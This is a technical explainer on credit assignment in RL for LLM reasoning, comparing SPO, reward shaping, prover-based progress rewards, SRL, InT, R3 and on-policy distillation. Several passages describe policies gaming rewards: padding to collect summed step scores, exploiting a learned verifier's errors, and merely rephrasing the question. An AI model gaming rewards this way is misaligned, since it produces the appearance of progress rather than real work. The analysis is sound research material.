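Estimating values at fewer points is one way to save tokens. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) places the boundaries between segments based on the probability the model gave each token. A token with a probability below 0.9 marks a place where the solution could have gone differently. SPO puts five such tokens in each segment and samples nine continuations at each boundary. Only these low-probability tokens receive the segment's credit, since the rest were nearly certain.

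With RhoMath 1.1B on GSM8K, SPO reached 56.7% accuracy and GRPO 45.7%. Restricting GRPO's updates to uncertain tokens, as SPO does, raised its accuracy to 53.6%, so much of the gap comes from that restriction rather than from sampling.

For long solutions, SPO arranges the samples in a tree. The policy writes six openings of 600 tokens, continues each in six ways for another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 complete solutions. The value of a segment is the average reward of the solutions that pass through it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of the alternatives at the same branching point. Because solutions share their beginnings, the first two levels take 25,200 tokens, compared with 259,200 if all 216 solutions were sampled separately. The policy also trains on all the samples used to estimate these values.

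The team compared the tree with GRPO on DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with at most 4,000 tokens. On MATH-500, with a limit of about 2,000 tokens, the tree version scored 73.6%, compared with 62.0% for GRPO. With about 4,000 tokens, the scores were 82.8% and 75.2%. With 32,000, they were 84.8% and 84.0%, close to the 83.8% the model had scored before this training. So the finer credit seems to have taught the model more about reaching its answers sooner than about solving new problems.

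The most careful comparison so far is evidence against sampling. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gave each method the same budget of tokens or training time, in 1,668 runs on six models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a reward based on sampled continuations beat GRPO per update, but finished 14.3 points behind with the same number of tokens and 7.8 points behind with the same training time. None of the four step-reward methods in the study beat GRPO, even when given the same training time.

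This conflicts with the earlier results, since SPO had also beaten GRPO in equal time. Weak baselines may partly explain the conflict. Kazemnejad and colleagues started GRPO from settings they had tuned for PPO and then adjusted only its KL penalty, and Guo and colleagues' GRPO gained eight points from one simple change to the update. Sampling also takes more compute as solutions get longer, and *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes the compute VinePPO needs as prohibitive for modern long reasoning. For now, there is little reason to expect that sampling at every step is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

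### Why rewarding progress is safe

Rewarding changes in value has an advantage over rewarding high scores, whatever the source of the estimates. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each partial solution, and add Φ(after) − Φ(before) to the reward for each step. For a solution that passes through the points s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the additions sum to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

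When the additions are summed over a solution, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving only the first and last. Φ(s₀) depends only on the problem, so if Φ is 0 for every finished solution, the additions change the total reward of all solutions to a problem by the same amount. The policy with the highest average reward before the change still has the highest afterward. The same argument applies from any point midway through a solution, so the best next step doesn't change either. Ng and colleagues proved this in 1999, and the technique is called potential-based reward shaping, with Φ as the potential.

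If Φ is the value itself, the potential of a finished solution is its reward r, and the total becomes r + (r − V(s₀)) = 2r − V(s₀), which ranks solutions as r does. In the failed attempt at the counting problem, the three steps get additions of 0, +0.50 and −0.75. A harmless remark gets 0 because it doesn't change the chance of success, so a policy can't raise its total by padding, whereas it can when its reward is the sum of positive PRM scores. Repeatedly making and repairing a mistake doesn't raise the total either.

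The guarantee holds even if Φ is inaccurate, though a poor Φ can slow training. Shaping also preserves the faults of the final reward. If a shortcut reaches the right answer more often than a careful derivation, the shortcut is still the best policy after shaping.

### Measuring progress with another model

If the policy almost never solves a problem, nearly all its continuations fail, and the estimated change in value is 0 at every step. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. The credit for a step is

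Q(step) + α × [V_prover(after) − V_prover(before)]

where Q is the policy's own chance of success after the step and α sets the weight on the prover's progress. Using the policy as its own prover would add nothing, because the policy gradient already takes the policy's own advantages into account.

A prover that is too weak fails after any step, and one that is too strong succeeds even after a step that only restates the question, so neither can distinguish useful steps from useless ones. Setlur and colleagues proved that a policy improves more when the prover's progress varies more among the policy's possible steps, and less when the prover ranks those steps very differently from the policy.

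A simple way to get a stronger prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If a step raises p from 5% to 10%, the prover's chance with K = 4 rises from 19% to 34%, about three times as much. But if a step raises p from 50% to 60%, the prover's chance rises only from 94% to 97%, and with K = 32 it is practically 100% before and after. When the team used such provers to guide a search for solutions, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32. Guo and colleagues point out that SPO could compute this kind of prover's values from the continuations it already has.

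For RL, Setlur and colleagues trained a process advantage verifier (PAV) to predict the prover's progress, then kept it fixed. Policies based on Gemma 2B and 9B, two of Google's open models, scored more than 7 points higher in final accuracy than policies trained with a learned outcome reward alone, and reached the same accuracy in about a sixth of the RL iterations. That count doesn't include the continuations needed to train the PAV. Both policies did best with the 2B model as prover, so the gain doesn't come from copying a stronger model.

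The formula lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because it credits each step only with its own progress, not with the later changes that would cancel it. Suppose one step gives the policy a 90% chance of success and raises the prover's chance by 10 points, while another gives the policy an 80% chance but raises the prover's by 50 points. With α = 1, the credits are 1.0 and 1.3, so training favors the worse step. A PAV is also learned, so a policy could exploit its errors. Rewarding steps for a strong prover's value rather than the change in that value led to policies that only rephrased the question.

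### Cheaper substitutes for sampling

The oldest substitute is a critic. Using a critic assumes that what it learned from other problems and solutions applies to the current one. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO runs, a token's credit was the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so a bad prediction added noise to the update but didn't change its average direction.

Researchers are still trying to build better critics. *TPPO* (2026) has the critic output a number for each token and sums these to get the log-odds of success, log(V/(1 − V)). Noticing the overlap raises the value from 0.25 to 0.75, so the numbers for that step's tokens would have to add up to about 2.2. The method uses no extra rollouts, but it still depends on the critic generalizing.

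When developers know the right answer, they can insert it after each step and measure the probability the model assigns to it. This assumes that a useful step makes the answer more predictable right away, but a step that sets up a calculation can be essential without doing so. He and Li found that the change in this probability correlated with the sampled change in value at 0.25 in successful solutions and 0.21 in failed ones. It therefore explains only about 5% of the variation between steps, although noise in the sampled values lowers the correlation somewhat.

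Piao and Park (2026), in *GeneralThinker*, put the right answer in the prompt. They compare each token's log-probability under that prompt with its log-probability under the reference model without the answer, and give more credit to tokens that the answer makes more likely. They assume that a token that fits the answer also helps to find it. Unrestricted adjustments could destabilize training, so they limit the size of the adjustments and don't let them reverse the sign of a solution's overall credit. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the adjustments raised the average on seven mathematics and science benchmarks from 31.5% to 34.0%, and more than half of that gain came from solving four more problems on AMC23.

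The cheapest substitute uses two models that already exist. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after RL with the reference model that the KL penalty kept it close to. Suppose RL has found the policy π* that best trades off reward against a penalty of β times the divergence from the reference π_ref. At each point, that policy has the form

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × e^(A*(a)/β)

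where A* is the advantage of action a under this best policy, with the penalty included. Taking logarithms gives

A*(a) = β × log(π*(a) / π_ref(a))

Oh and colleagues call this quantity the progress advantage. If RL has raised the probability of "+" from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowered that of "=" from 0.6 to 0.3, their progress advantages are +0.69β and −0.69β. Adding or averaging the progress advantages of the tokens in a step gives a score for that step.

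The formula is exact only if training reached the best policy and π_ref is the reference policy used in training. Published pairs of models often differ by supervised fine-tuning as well as RL, so the ratio also reflects changes in style. Oh and colleagues recommend a reference that is neither too far from the trained model nor too close to it. They extend the result to RL without a KL penalty by assuming that clipping keeps the trained model close to the reference. This assumption is doubtful for a long run, because clipping limits the distance from the policy that generated the latest rollouts, and small changes can add up over thousands of updates.

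They tested the score on finished models, not during training. It helped choose the best of an agent's eight attempts, predict whether an attempt would fail, and locate the step that caused a failure, and it generally did better than trained reward models. It is less clear that the score would help train the same model further, since it measures what RL has already taught that model.

### Agents that act over many turns

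An agent works in turns, each made up of the model's response, which is often a tool call, and any result the tool returns. Zhang's survey of credit assignment covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026, and 35 of its 56 core methods deal at least partly with agents. Agent tasks can take 10 to 100 turns or more. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With tasks this long, developers have to work out which turn mattered before asking which of its tokens did.

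Sampling gets much harder when a trajectory has 64 turns. Estimating the value of each turn from 16 continuations, with 32 turns left on average, would take about 33,000 further turns, each with its own tool calls.

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) avoids these continuations for agents that search for information. The method samples several complete attempts at a question and groups the final answers by meaning. Each group gets a weight based on how common the answer is and how well the retrieved evidence supports it. A turn's reward is the change it makes in the log-probability of the attempt's final answer, multiplied by the weight of that answer's group. If a search raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and the weight is 0.7, the turn's reward is 0.7 × log 4, or about 0.97.

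This method needs no answer key. On seven question-answering benchmarks, it beat other methods that work without an answer key but score only whole attempts. Its average score was close to that of RL with known answers, but lower. The rewards within an attempt telescope, as in potential-based shaping. But the potential depends on the answer the attempt will give later, so the total reward isn't the same for all attempts, and the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't apply. A turn that leads toward a popular wrong answer can still earn a reward.

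Continuing from the middle of an agent's work also requires restoring its environment, which the transcript only describes. This problem mostly doesn't arise in mathematics, where the text is nearly everything, though Zhang notes that feeding it back in can differ slightly from resuming the original computation. Suppose an agent deletes a file at turn 12, and a developer later restarts it from the transcript of the first 11 turns. The transcript describes a folder with the file in it, but the file is gone. A fair comparison requires restoring the folder too, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

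Zhang shows that developers can measure a turn's effect directly if they can restore the full state before it. From that state, they run the agent's actual action and an alternative, let a policy complete the task each time, and average the difference in final reward over many repetitions. This gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect relative to that alternative, under that policy. The choice of alternative matters because the same action can be better than doing nothing but worse than another tool call.

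Without restoration, even unlimited logs may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin flip, which a web page can make concrete. Half the time, the page shows a banner that the text log doesn't record. The agent signs in whenever it sees the banner and never otherwise, and it always completes the task. These logs fit two opposite situations:

| | If there is a banner | If there is no banner | Average effect of signing in |
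|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | The task would fail without signing in | Signing in would make no difference | +1/2 |
| Situation B | Signing in makes no difference | The task would fail if the agent signed in | −1/2 |

The logs are identical in both situations. They show the same text, the agent signing in half the time, and a reward of 1 every time. No method that uses only these logs can distinguish +1/2 from −1/2, however much data it has.

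The proof holds only if the agent's choice is linked to something missing from the log. If the log contains everything the agent saw, and the agent sometimes signs in and sometimes doesn't after the same text, developers can compare the two groups of runs without that problem. Agents rarely reach the same text twice after many turns, so the comparison needs either a restored environment or a model that generalizes across similar histories. Zhang treats scores from critics, process reward models and other learned judges as predictions rather than measured effects until someone has checked them against reruns.

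## Learning single steps from expert solutions

A worked solution contains good steps as well as a right answer. SFT trains the model to copy the solution, while outcome-only RL uses just the answer. Several newer methods use the solution to train the model on one step, or one stretch of steps, at a time, without a process reward model. They differ mainly in who wrote the text before the step being learned.

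### Supervised Reinforcement Learning

Outcome-only RL learns nothing from a problem the model never solves, and Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method for such problems. Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) turns one expert solution into a series of short exercises:

1. Software cuts a strong model's correct solution into N steps. For mathematics, another model first rewrites the solution as numbered steps with short titles.
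2. Each step except the last becomes an exercise. The prompt contains the problem and all the expert's steps up to that point.
3. The policy thinks for as long as it likes in a marked section, then writes only the next step.
4. A program scores that step from 0 to 1 for its textual similarity to the expert's. A response in the wrong format gets −1.
5. GRPO compares eight responses to the same exercise and updates the policy.

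Suppose an expert solves the counting problem in four steps: count 50 and 20, count the overlap of 10, combine the three numbers, and state the answer. This solution gives three exercises. In the third, the policy starts with the three counts and only has to combine them.

The similarity score doesn't cover the thinking, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so thinking that leads to an expert-like step becomes more likely. This is still outcome-based RL, but the outcome is a single step and the reward can take many values. Eight wrong attempts at a step will therefore usually get different scores, instead of the 0 that eight failed attempts at a whole problem would all get. The method also needs no answer checker, because it compares each step with the expert's.

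### Scoring a step by its characters

The similarity score is 2M/T, where T is the total length of the two steps and M is the length of the text they share. Deng and colleagues compute M with a standard Python tool, which finds the longest run of characters that appears in both steps and then searches in the same way to its left and right.

Take the equation 3x + 5 = 17, and suppose the expert's next step is "3x = 12", which has seven characters including spaces.

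| The model's step | Is it valid? | Length | Shared characters (M) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x = 12 | Yes | 7 | 7 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| 3x = 15 | No | 7 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| x = 4 | Yes | 5 | 4 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
| 12 = 3x | Yes | 7 | 3 | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The wrong step shares "3x = 1" with the expert's step. The step "x = 4" is correct and further along, but it shares only "x = ". The last step is the expert's equation with its sides swapped. Its longest shared run is the equals sign and the spaces around it, and once those are aligned, the text on either side doesn't match.

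In GRPO, these scores matter only relative to the rest of the group. If four of eight responses are "3x = 12", two are "3x = 15" and two are "x = 4", the mean score is 0.88. Before division by the standard deviation, the wrong step, "3x = 15", gets −0.02, and the valid shortcut, "x = 4", gets −0.21, a penalty about nine times as large. If half the responses are "3x = 15" and half are "x = 4", so that none matches the expert, the wrong step gets +0.10 and training makes it more likely.

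Small errors are even harder to detect in longer steps. A 200-character step with one wrong digit scores 0.995. In the counting problem, the faulty line 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 scores 0.83 against the expert's 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. The line 4 × 10 = 40, from the valid last-digit method, scores only 0.53.

The expert's exact step gets the highest score, so a policy that maximized this reward would write correct steps. Short of that maximum, the reward gives partial credit for similarity to the expert's step, whether or not the policy's step is sound. It helps only if the policy's correct steps tend to resemble the expert's more than its wrong steps do. That's plausible when the expert's earlier steps have already fixed the approach and notation, but Deng and colleagues didn't measure it. They found that including the next step's title in the prompt improved results further. This makes sense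 because a policy given the title is less likely to lose points for taking a different step from the expert's.

Other teams have run into the same weakness. *RMSWeb* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, compares the fields that matter for each action rather than general text similarity, which scores values like "100" and "1000" as near matches. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tried rewarding word overlap with a reference solution's reasoning. The overlap reward worked less well than one based on a graph of known facts, and it couldn't check whether the connections between the words made sense.

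For texts of 200 characters or more, the Python tool also has a default setting that prevents it from starting a match at a very common character. In a long paragraph, this rules out most of the alphabet. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which uses the same tool to compare the structure of programs, turns this setting off. Deng and colleagues don't mention doing so.

### Results from a thousand hard problems

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 difficult questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and held out 60 questions for validation. Their headline average combines seven scores, one on Minerva and two each on AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. For each of those three benchmarks, the model is scored once when it always chooses its most probable token and once as an average over 32 samples. The last column below averages only the three sampled scores, which are less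 noisy.

| Training | All seven scores (%) | Three sampled scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| SFT on R1's long reasoning | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| SFT on R1's final solutions | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| SFT on R1's final solutions, then outcome-only RL | 17.4 | 15.7 |
| Outcome-only RL | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| SRL | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| SRL, then outcome-only RL | 28.3 | 24.7 |
| SRL without filtering | 24.7 | 22.1 |
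| Similarity reward for the whole solution at once | 25.9 | 23.5 |

The headline result overstates SRL's gain. The paper reports an average of 27.6 for SRL, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong. A single AIME problem changes a one-attempt score by 3.3 points. On the sampled scores, SRL beats outcome-only RL by 0.4 points, or by 1.2 when outcome-only RL follows it.

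The filter in the ablation discards exercises on which all eight responses get nearly the same score. Without it, SRL did no better than the untrained model. The outcome-only RL run had a similar filter, so its comparison with SRL is fair in that respect. Rewarding similarity one step at a time beat rewarding it for the whole solution by 1.7 points on the headline average, though by only 0.5 on the sampled scores.

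With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, outcome-only RL raised the average from 16.4% to 17.7%, and SRL followed by RL raised it to 19.5%. The trained models also began to alternate between thinking and writing steps, sometimes stopping to check a result, without producing longer solutions. The evaluation prompt allowed thinking sections anywhere, so this pattern was at least partly prompted.

The improvement was larger in software engineering. Here a step is a command, such as a search through a folder of code. The prompt contains the expert's earlier commands and what they returned, so training doesn't have to run the commands, which saves time when programs are slow to test. Deng and colleagues cut 5,000 successful trajectories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on them. They tested the trained model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real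 programming issues.

| Model | Given the files to repair (%) | Has to find the files itself (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| SWE-Gym-7B (SFT) | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| SRL | 14.8 | 8.6 |

Both trained models started from the same base, so Deng and colleagues call this a fair comparison of SRL with SFT. But SWE-Gym-7B must have learned from different trajectories, because it came out before Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Better data may explain some of the difference between 4.2% and 8.6% (about 22 issues). An SFT run on the same 5,000 trajectories would have shown how much.

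### Was a thousand examples too few for SFT?

In the mathematics experiments, SFT made the model much worse, and RL afterward barely helped. The 7-billion-parameter model released with s1K scored even lower on the same tests, at 11.7%, so the drop isn't just the result of one badly tuned run.

But small models often get worse after SFT on a limited number of long solutions. *Through the Valley* (2025) found this with 8,000 examples, and the models' responses also became much longer. With more examples, all the models recovered at least partly, and the larger ones recovered faster. These results suggest that 1,000 examples would leave a 7-billion-parameter model near its worst performance. Limozin and colleagues got SFT followed by RL to work well on a model of about this size with 46,000 examples.

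The baseline that combined SFT with RL had another disadvantage. Its SFT stage used R1's final solutions without the long reasoning, and Ren and colleagues had found that models learn far less from such solutions. Deng and colleagues do not report a run that applied RL after SFT on the long reasoning.

So the baseline's weak performance probably reflects the size and type of the dataset more than SFT in general. SRL looks like a reasonable way to use a small set of very hard problems, but the results don't show that it would beat SFT on tens of thousands of solutions.

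### The same reward for tool calls

*DeepTool*, by He, Ding and colleagues (2026), applies the same similarity score to models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. At each turn the model thinks, writes code and reads the output. The prompt again contains the expert's history, and the reward compares only the model's code or final answer with the expert's.

The main difference is that the expert trajectories contain planted mistakes. While a larger model writes them, software sometimes breaks the model's code, for instance by misspelling "import" as "imprt", or leaves the code unchanged but returns a fake error, such as a timeout. The larger model then has to recover, so the examples include repairs that polished solutions leave out. SFT used 8,000 problems with a 10% chance of such an error at each code step, and RL used a different set with a 20% chance.

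For Qwen2.5-7B, RL with the similarity reward raised the average over seven benchmarks from 43.8% after SFT to 48.6%. Most of the gain came from MATH-500 (70.4% to 84.7%), OlympiadBench (38.5% to 48.8%) and HMMT 2025 (20.4% to 28.6%), while AMC23 fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. For Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 46.4% to 49.4%, but AIME 2025 fell from 35.0% to 30.0%. The paper's most striking result is a rise on AIME 2024 from 3.2% to 40.4%, but SFT had already brought the model to 38.3%, so RL with the similarity reward added only 2.1 points.

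He and colleagues didn't run outcome-only RL from the same SFT model. Their results show that more training with this reward helped on most tests, but not that comparing code with an expert's works better than checking the answer.

### Starting near the end of a solution

An expert's steps can also make an ordinary outcome reward more informative. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the policy most of a correct solution, let it write the rest, and reward only the final answer. As training goes on, they move the starting point back toward the beginning of the solution.

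In the earlier problem with 20 steps and two choices at each, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it starts after the expert's 19th step, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last choice. If it then starts after the 18th, it has one unfamiliar choice to make before one it already knows. Moving the start back one step at a time divides the problem into 20 easy stages, each with one new choice to learn. Credit assignment also becomes easier, because when the later steps are reliable, the final reward depends mostly on the step being learned.

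In practice, accuracy dropped each time the starting point moved. Xi and colleagues therefore mixed all the starting points, usually five or six per solution, from the beginning of training, and called this version R3. R3 lacks the strict order that the argument relies on, but it worked better. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy over eight reasoning tasks was 60.2% after SFT, 61.5% after SFT followed by ordinary RL, 62.8% with the staged version and 65.6% with R3.

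Some of the gain may depend on details of the reward. On grade-school mathematics, the policy also got a reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer if it was a number. Without this bonus, R3's score fell from 50.5% to 44.6%, about the same as ordinary RL's score.

Deng and colleagues reran R3 on their 1,000 hard problems, where it averaged 26.6%. The figure they give for SRL is one point higher, but the average of SRL's listed scores is only 0.3 points higher. Most of SRL's advantage over ordinary RL might therefore come from starting partway through an expert's solution, and the similarity score might add little.

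PrefixRL, a newer related method, doesn't need an outside expert. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sample from the base model until it happens to solve a hard problem, then use the beginning of that solution as a starting point for RL. They choose prefixes from which the model has a reasonable chance of finishing the problem. RL updates only the tokens the policy writes after the prefix, and training also includes the original problems without prefixes.

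The team proved that training a model to continue partial solutions is compatible with training it to solve problems from scratch. If some optimal policy that the model can represent would write exactly the stored solutions, then any policy that does best on a mixture of both kinds of problem also does best on the original problems. In experiments, even training only on problems with a beginning supplied improved performance on problems without one, sometimes through strategies that differed from the one in the supplied beginning.

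On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PrefixRL was twice as compute-efficient as running SFT on the same stored solutions and then RL, counting the compute used to find those solutions. With equal compute, its pass@1 on AIME 2025 was 12 points higher.

### Correcting the model's own first error

SRL, DeepTool and R3 all give the model a beginning written by someone else. In Intervention Training (InT), the beginning comes from the model's own failed attempt. Yang and colleagues developed it with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and no larger model is involved in proposing the corrections:

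1. The model attempts a problem and gets it wrong.
2. The same model receives its attempt and a reference solution, checks the attempt step by step, and identifies the first error.
3. It writes one replacement for that step, usually under 200 tokens long. The team discards replacements that give away the final answer.
4. The model writes 32 continuations from the replacement. The team keeps the replacement if at least one continuation reaches the right answer.
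5. SFT trains the model on the attempt up to the error, followed by the replacement.
6. Ordinary outcome-only RL follows.

The method relies on it being easier for a model to compare its work with a reference solution than to solve the problem. A model that can't solve the counting problem may still identify, when given the reference, that its line 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 doesn't account for the overlap. It could then write, "But 10 numbers are multiples of both, so I need to add them back."

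To test the replacements before any training, the team used 334 olympiad-level problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts.

| Where the new attempts start | Success rate (%) | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.098 | 40 |
| Just before the first error | 0.073 | 31 |
| Just after the first error | 0.071 | 29 |
| After a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.171 | 47 |
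| After a replacement written with the reference solution | 1.56 | 80 |
| After a replacement by a 30-billion-parameter model | 2.87 | 101 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize the 22-fold increase from 0.071% to 1.56%. Starting over is a tougher comparison, and against that the increase is 16-fold, with twice as many problems solved. (The two columns don't quite fit together. With 32 attempts per problem, solving 29 of 334 would require a success rate of at least 0.27%. The rates may average over several failed attempts per problem.)

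In the second and third rows, the true advantage of the supposed first errors is almost zero. The model's chances of success were so low to begin with that no error could reduce them much, so the table doesn't show whether the model located its errors correctly. The gain comes from the replacement's content, most of which comes from the reference solution, so the replacement is effectively a hint placed where the attempt went wrong.

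This may be a better place for a hint than the beginning, since most first errors come late in a long attempt. On 176 other difficult cases, hints taken from the first third of the reference solution led to 11 solved problems, replacements led to 18, and both together led to 25. But the comparison puts hints at a disadvantage, because the team had chosen cases in which 16 attempts with hints had already failed.

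### Which tokens to train on

The team then tested which parts of a corrected attempt to include in SFT, using 235 problems.

| What the model trained on | Problems solved | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt up to the error, then the replacement | 202 | 7.71 |
| The same, without checking that a replacement can lead to success | 196 | 5.06 |
| The replacement only | 162 | 2.87 |
| The attempt up to the error, the replacement and a successful continuation | 111 | 2.31 |

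Training on the replacement alone did worse, perhaps because the model then tends to begin differently and make other errors, which the replacement does not correct. Keeping the beginning has little downside because the model wrote it, so much of the SFT update comes from the replacement.

More surprisingly, adding a successful continuation nearly halved the number of problems solved. Yang and colleagues suggest that copying a complete solution limits what the model will explore later. But they measured this drop before RL, so the harm had already happened during SFT.

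For the main experiment, the team collected usable replacements for 1,076 hard problems and ran 400 steps of GRPO after SFT. The four tests below consist of olympiad-style problems released after the base model. Two use pass@1 and two use pass@8.

| Training | IMO-AnswerBench (%) | Average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| RL only | 23.5 | 32.0 |
| RL with the beginning of a reference solution as a hint | 16.9 | 29.9 |
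| SFT on reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 21.2 |
| SFT on the model's own rewritten solutions, then RL | 15.5 | 28.7 |
| InT, then RL | 25.6 | 34.9 |

InT followed by RL raised accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench by almost 14 points, but RL alone raised it by nearly 12. The remaining two points come from 40 problems the team selected by hand. Averaged over all four tests, InT added three points to RL alone. The paper reports a larger lead, 33.7% against 28.3%, because its average includes the reward on the training problems, where InT more than doubled the result of RL alone. InT also used extra compute before RL began, for the failed attempts, the corrections and the 32 continuations of each.

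Still, InT did much better than SFT on reference solutions. Both methods had access to the same kind of expert knowledge, but copying it directly made the model worse. Yang and colleagues measured how likely each kind of training text was under the base model. InT's examples were the most likely, followed by the model's rewritten solutions, R1's solutions and the reference solutions. Performance after SFT followed roughly the same order.

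They attribute the damage to unfamiliar text, which made the model's token choices more random. By contrast, *POPE* (2026) found that SFT before RL made a model's choices too predictable, so that its rollouts became near-duplicates, and Setlur, Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse. Their SFT examples consisted wholly or mostly of successful solutions sampled from the model itself, which may explain the difference. Training on a few of its own successes could narrow what a model writes, while brief training on unfamiliar text could make its token choices more random. InT left the randomness close to the base model's.

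### Whose earlier steps the model sees

These methods differ in how well they prepare a model to continue from its own earlier steps, including the wrong ones.

| Method | Text before the part being learned | Part being learned | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRL | An expert's correct steps | The next step | Similarity to the expert's step |
| DeepTool | An expert's steps, some with planted errors | The next piece of code or the answer | Similarity to the expert's code or answer |
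| R3 | An expert's correct steps | The rest of the solution | Final answer |
| PrefixRL | The start of a correct solution, usually the base model's own | The rest of the solution | Final answer |
| InT | The model's own attempt, up to its first error | One replacement step | SFT on the correction |

In SRL, the policy writes its own next step, but the following exercise always starts from the expert's version of that step. If the policy miscounts the multiples of 2 as 45, no later SRL exercise will include that line. Like SFT, SRL therefore doesn't train the policy to continue from its own mistakes, and the T²ε bound on imitation errors from Ross and colleagues applies to both.

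Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy in their 2011 paper. Their algorithm, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, trains on the answers, and repeats. Suppose the learner departs from the expert with probability ε in its own situations, and one wrong choice adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. Then

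J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + u × T × ε

With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the extra cost is at most 0.5, compared with 10 under the older bound. The improvement depends on u being small, meaning that an expert could still correct the attempt after a mistake.

InT resembles one round of DAgger, with the model and a reference solution in place of the expert. Unlike DAgger, however, InT corrects the first error before it enters the text, so the model learns to avoid the mistake but not to recover from it. InT also collects corrections only once, although SFT and RL then change which mistakes the model makes. R3, PrefixRL and the RL that follows SRL or InT partly make up for this, because the policy has to continue from whatever steps it generates after the starting point.

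Two newer methods for agents make more use of situations the model reached itself. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) returns to states that the policy reached and tries both the policy's own actions and actions suggested by a coach. It runs several continuations from each action, then fine-tunes the policy on the action that succeeded most often. If every action fails, it discards the state. This is closer to DAgger because the policy may already have made a mistake before reaching the state, but developers must be able to restore the environment to that state.

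*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the similarity score but applies it to complete failed attempts. A learned model compares each step of the failed attempt with each step of a successful reference. A step earns credit only if it matches a later point in the reference than any already credited, so an agent that opens the same page five times earns credit for it at most once. But an agent that takes a valid route unlike the reference earns nothing for it, just as "12 = 3x" scores less than "3x = 15".

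## Having a teacher model score every token the student writes

DAgger needs an expert who can judge any situation the learner gets into, and a stronger language model can do this at every token. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained, called the student, writes a solution. A teacher model then computes the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab compares this to grading each of a chess novice's own moves on a scale from blunder to brilliant.

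This method fills the empty cell in the two-by-two table because the student writes the trajectories, as in outcome-only RL, and every token gets feedback, as in SFT. It needs no answer key, and it can score unfinished solutions because the teacher only has to process the text.

### The objective, token by token

The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence. If S and T are the student's and teacher's distributions over the next token, then

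KL(S ‖ T) = Σᵥ S(v) × log(S(v) / T(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match, and it is large when the student often writes tokens that the teacher almost never would. Training minimizes it at each position in the student's own solutions.

The cheapest version looks only at the token yₜ that the student actually wrote and uses the reward

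log T(yₜ) − log S(yₜ)

The average of this reward over the student's possible tokens is exactly −KL(S ‖ T). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the most common version in earlier work.

Suppose the student's solution to the counting problem contains the faulty line 100 − 50 − 20 = 30. The rewards for its last three tokens might be:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
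|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.17 |
| = | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.98 | +0.03 |

The teacher penalizes "=", where the student should have written "+" to add back the overlap. It gives the wrong answer, 30, a small positive reward, because 30 is the right result for the line as written. GRPO would give all three tokens the same negative credit. Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real solution to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the tokens that began the misguided lines of reasoning got large penalties but the wrong final answer got none.

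In this version, a token's credit doesn't include the rewards of later tokens. Including them would be more mathematically correct, since an early choice affects what the student writes next, but the Lab found no benefit in practice.

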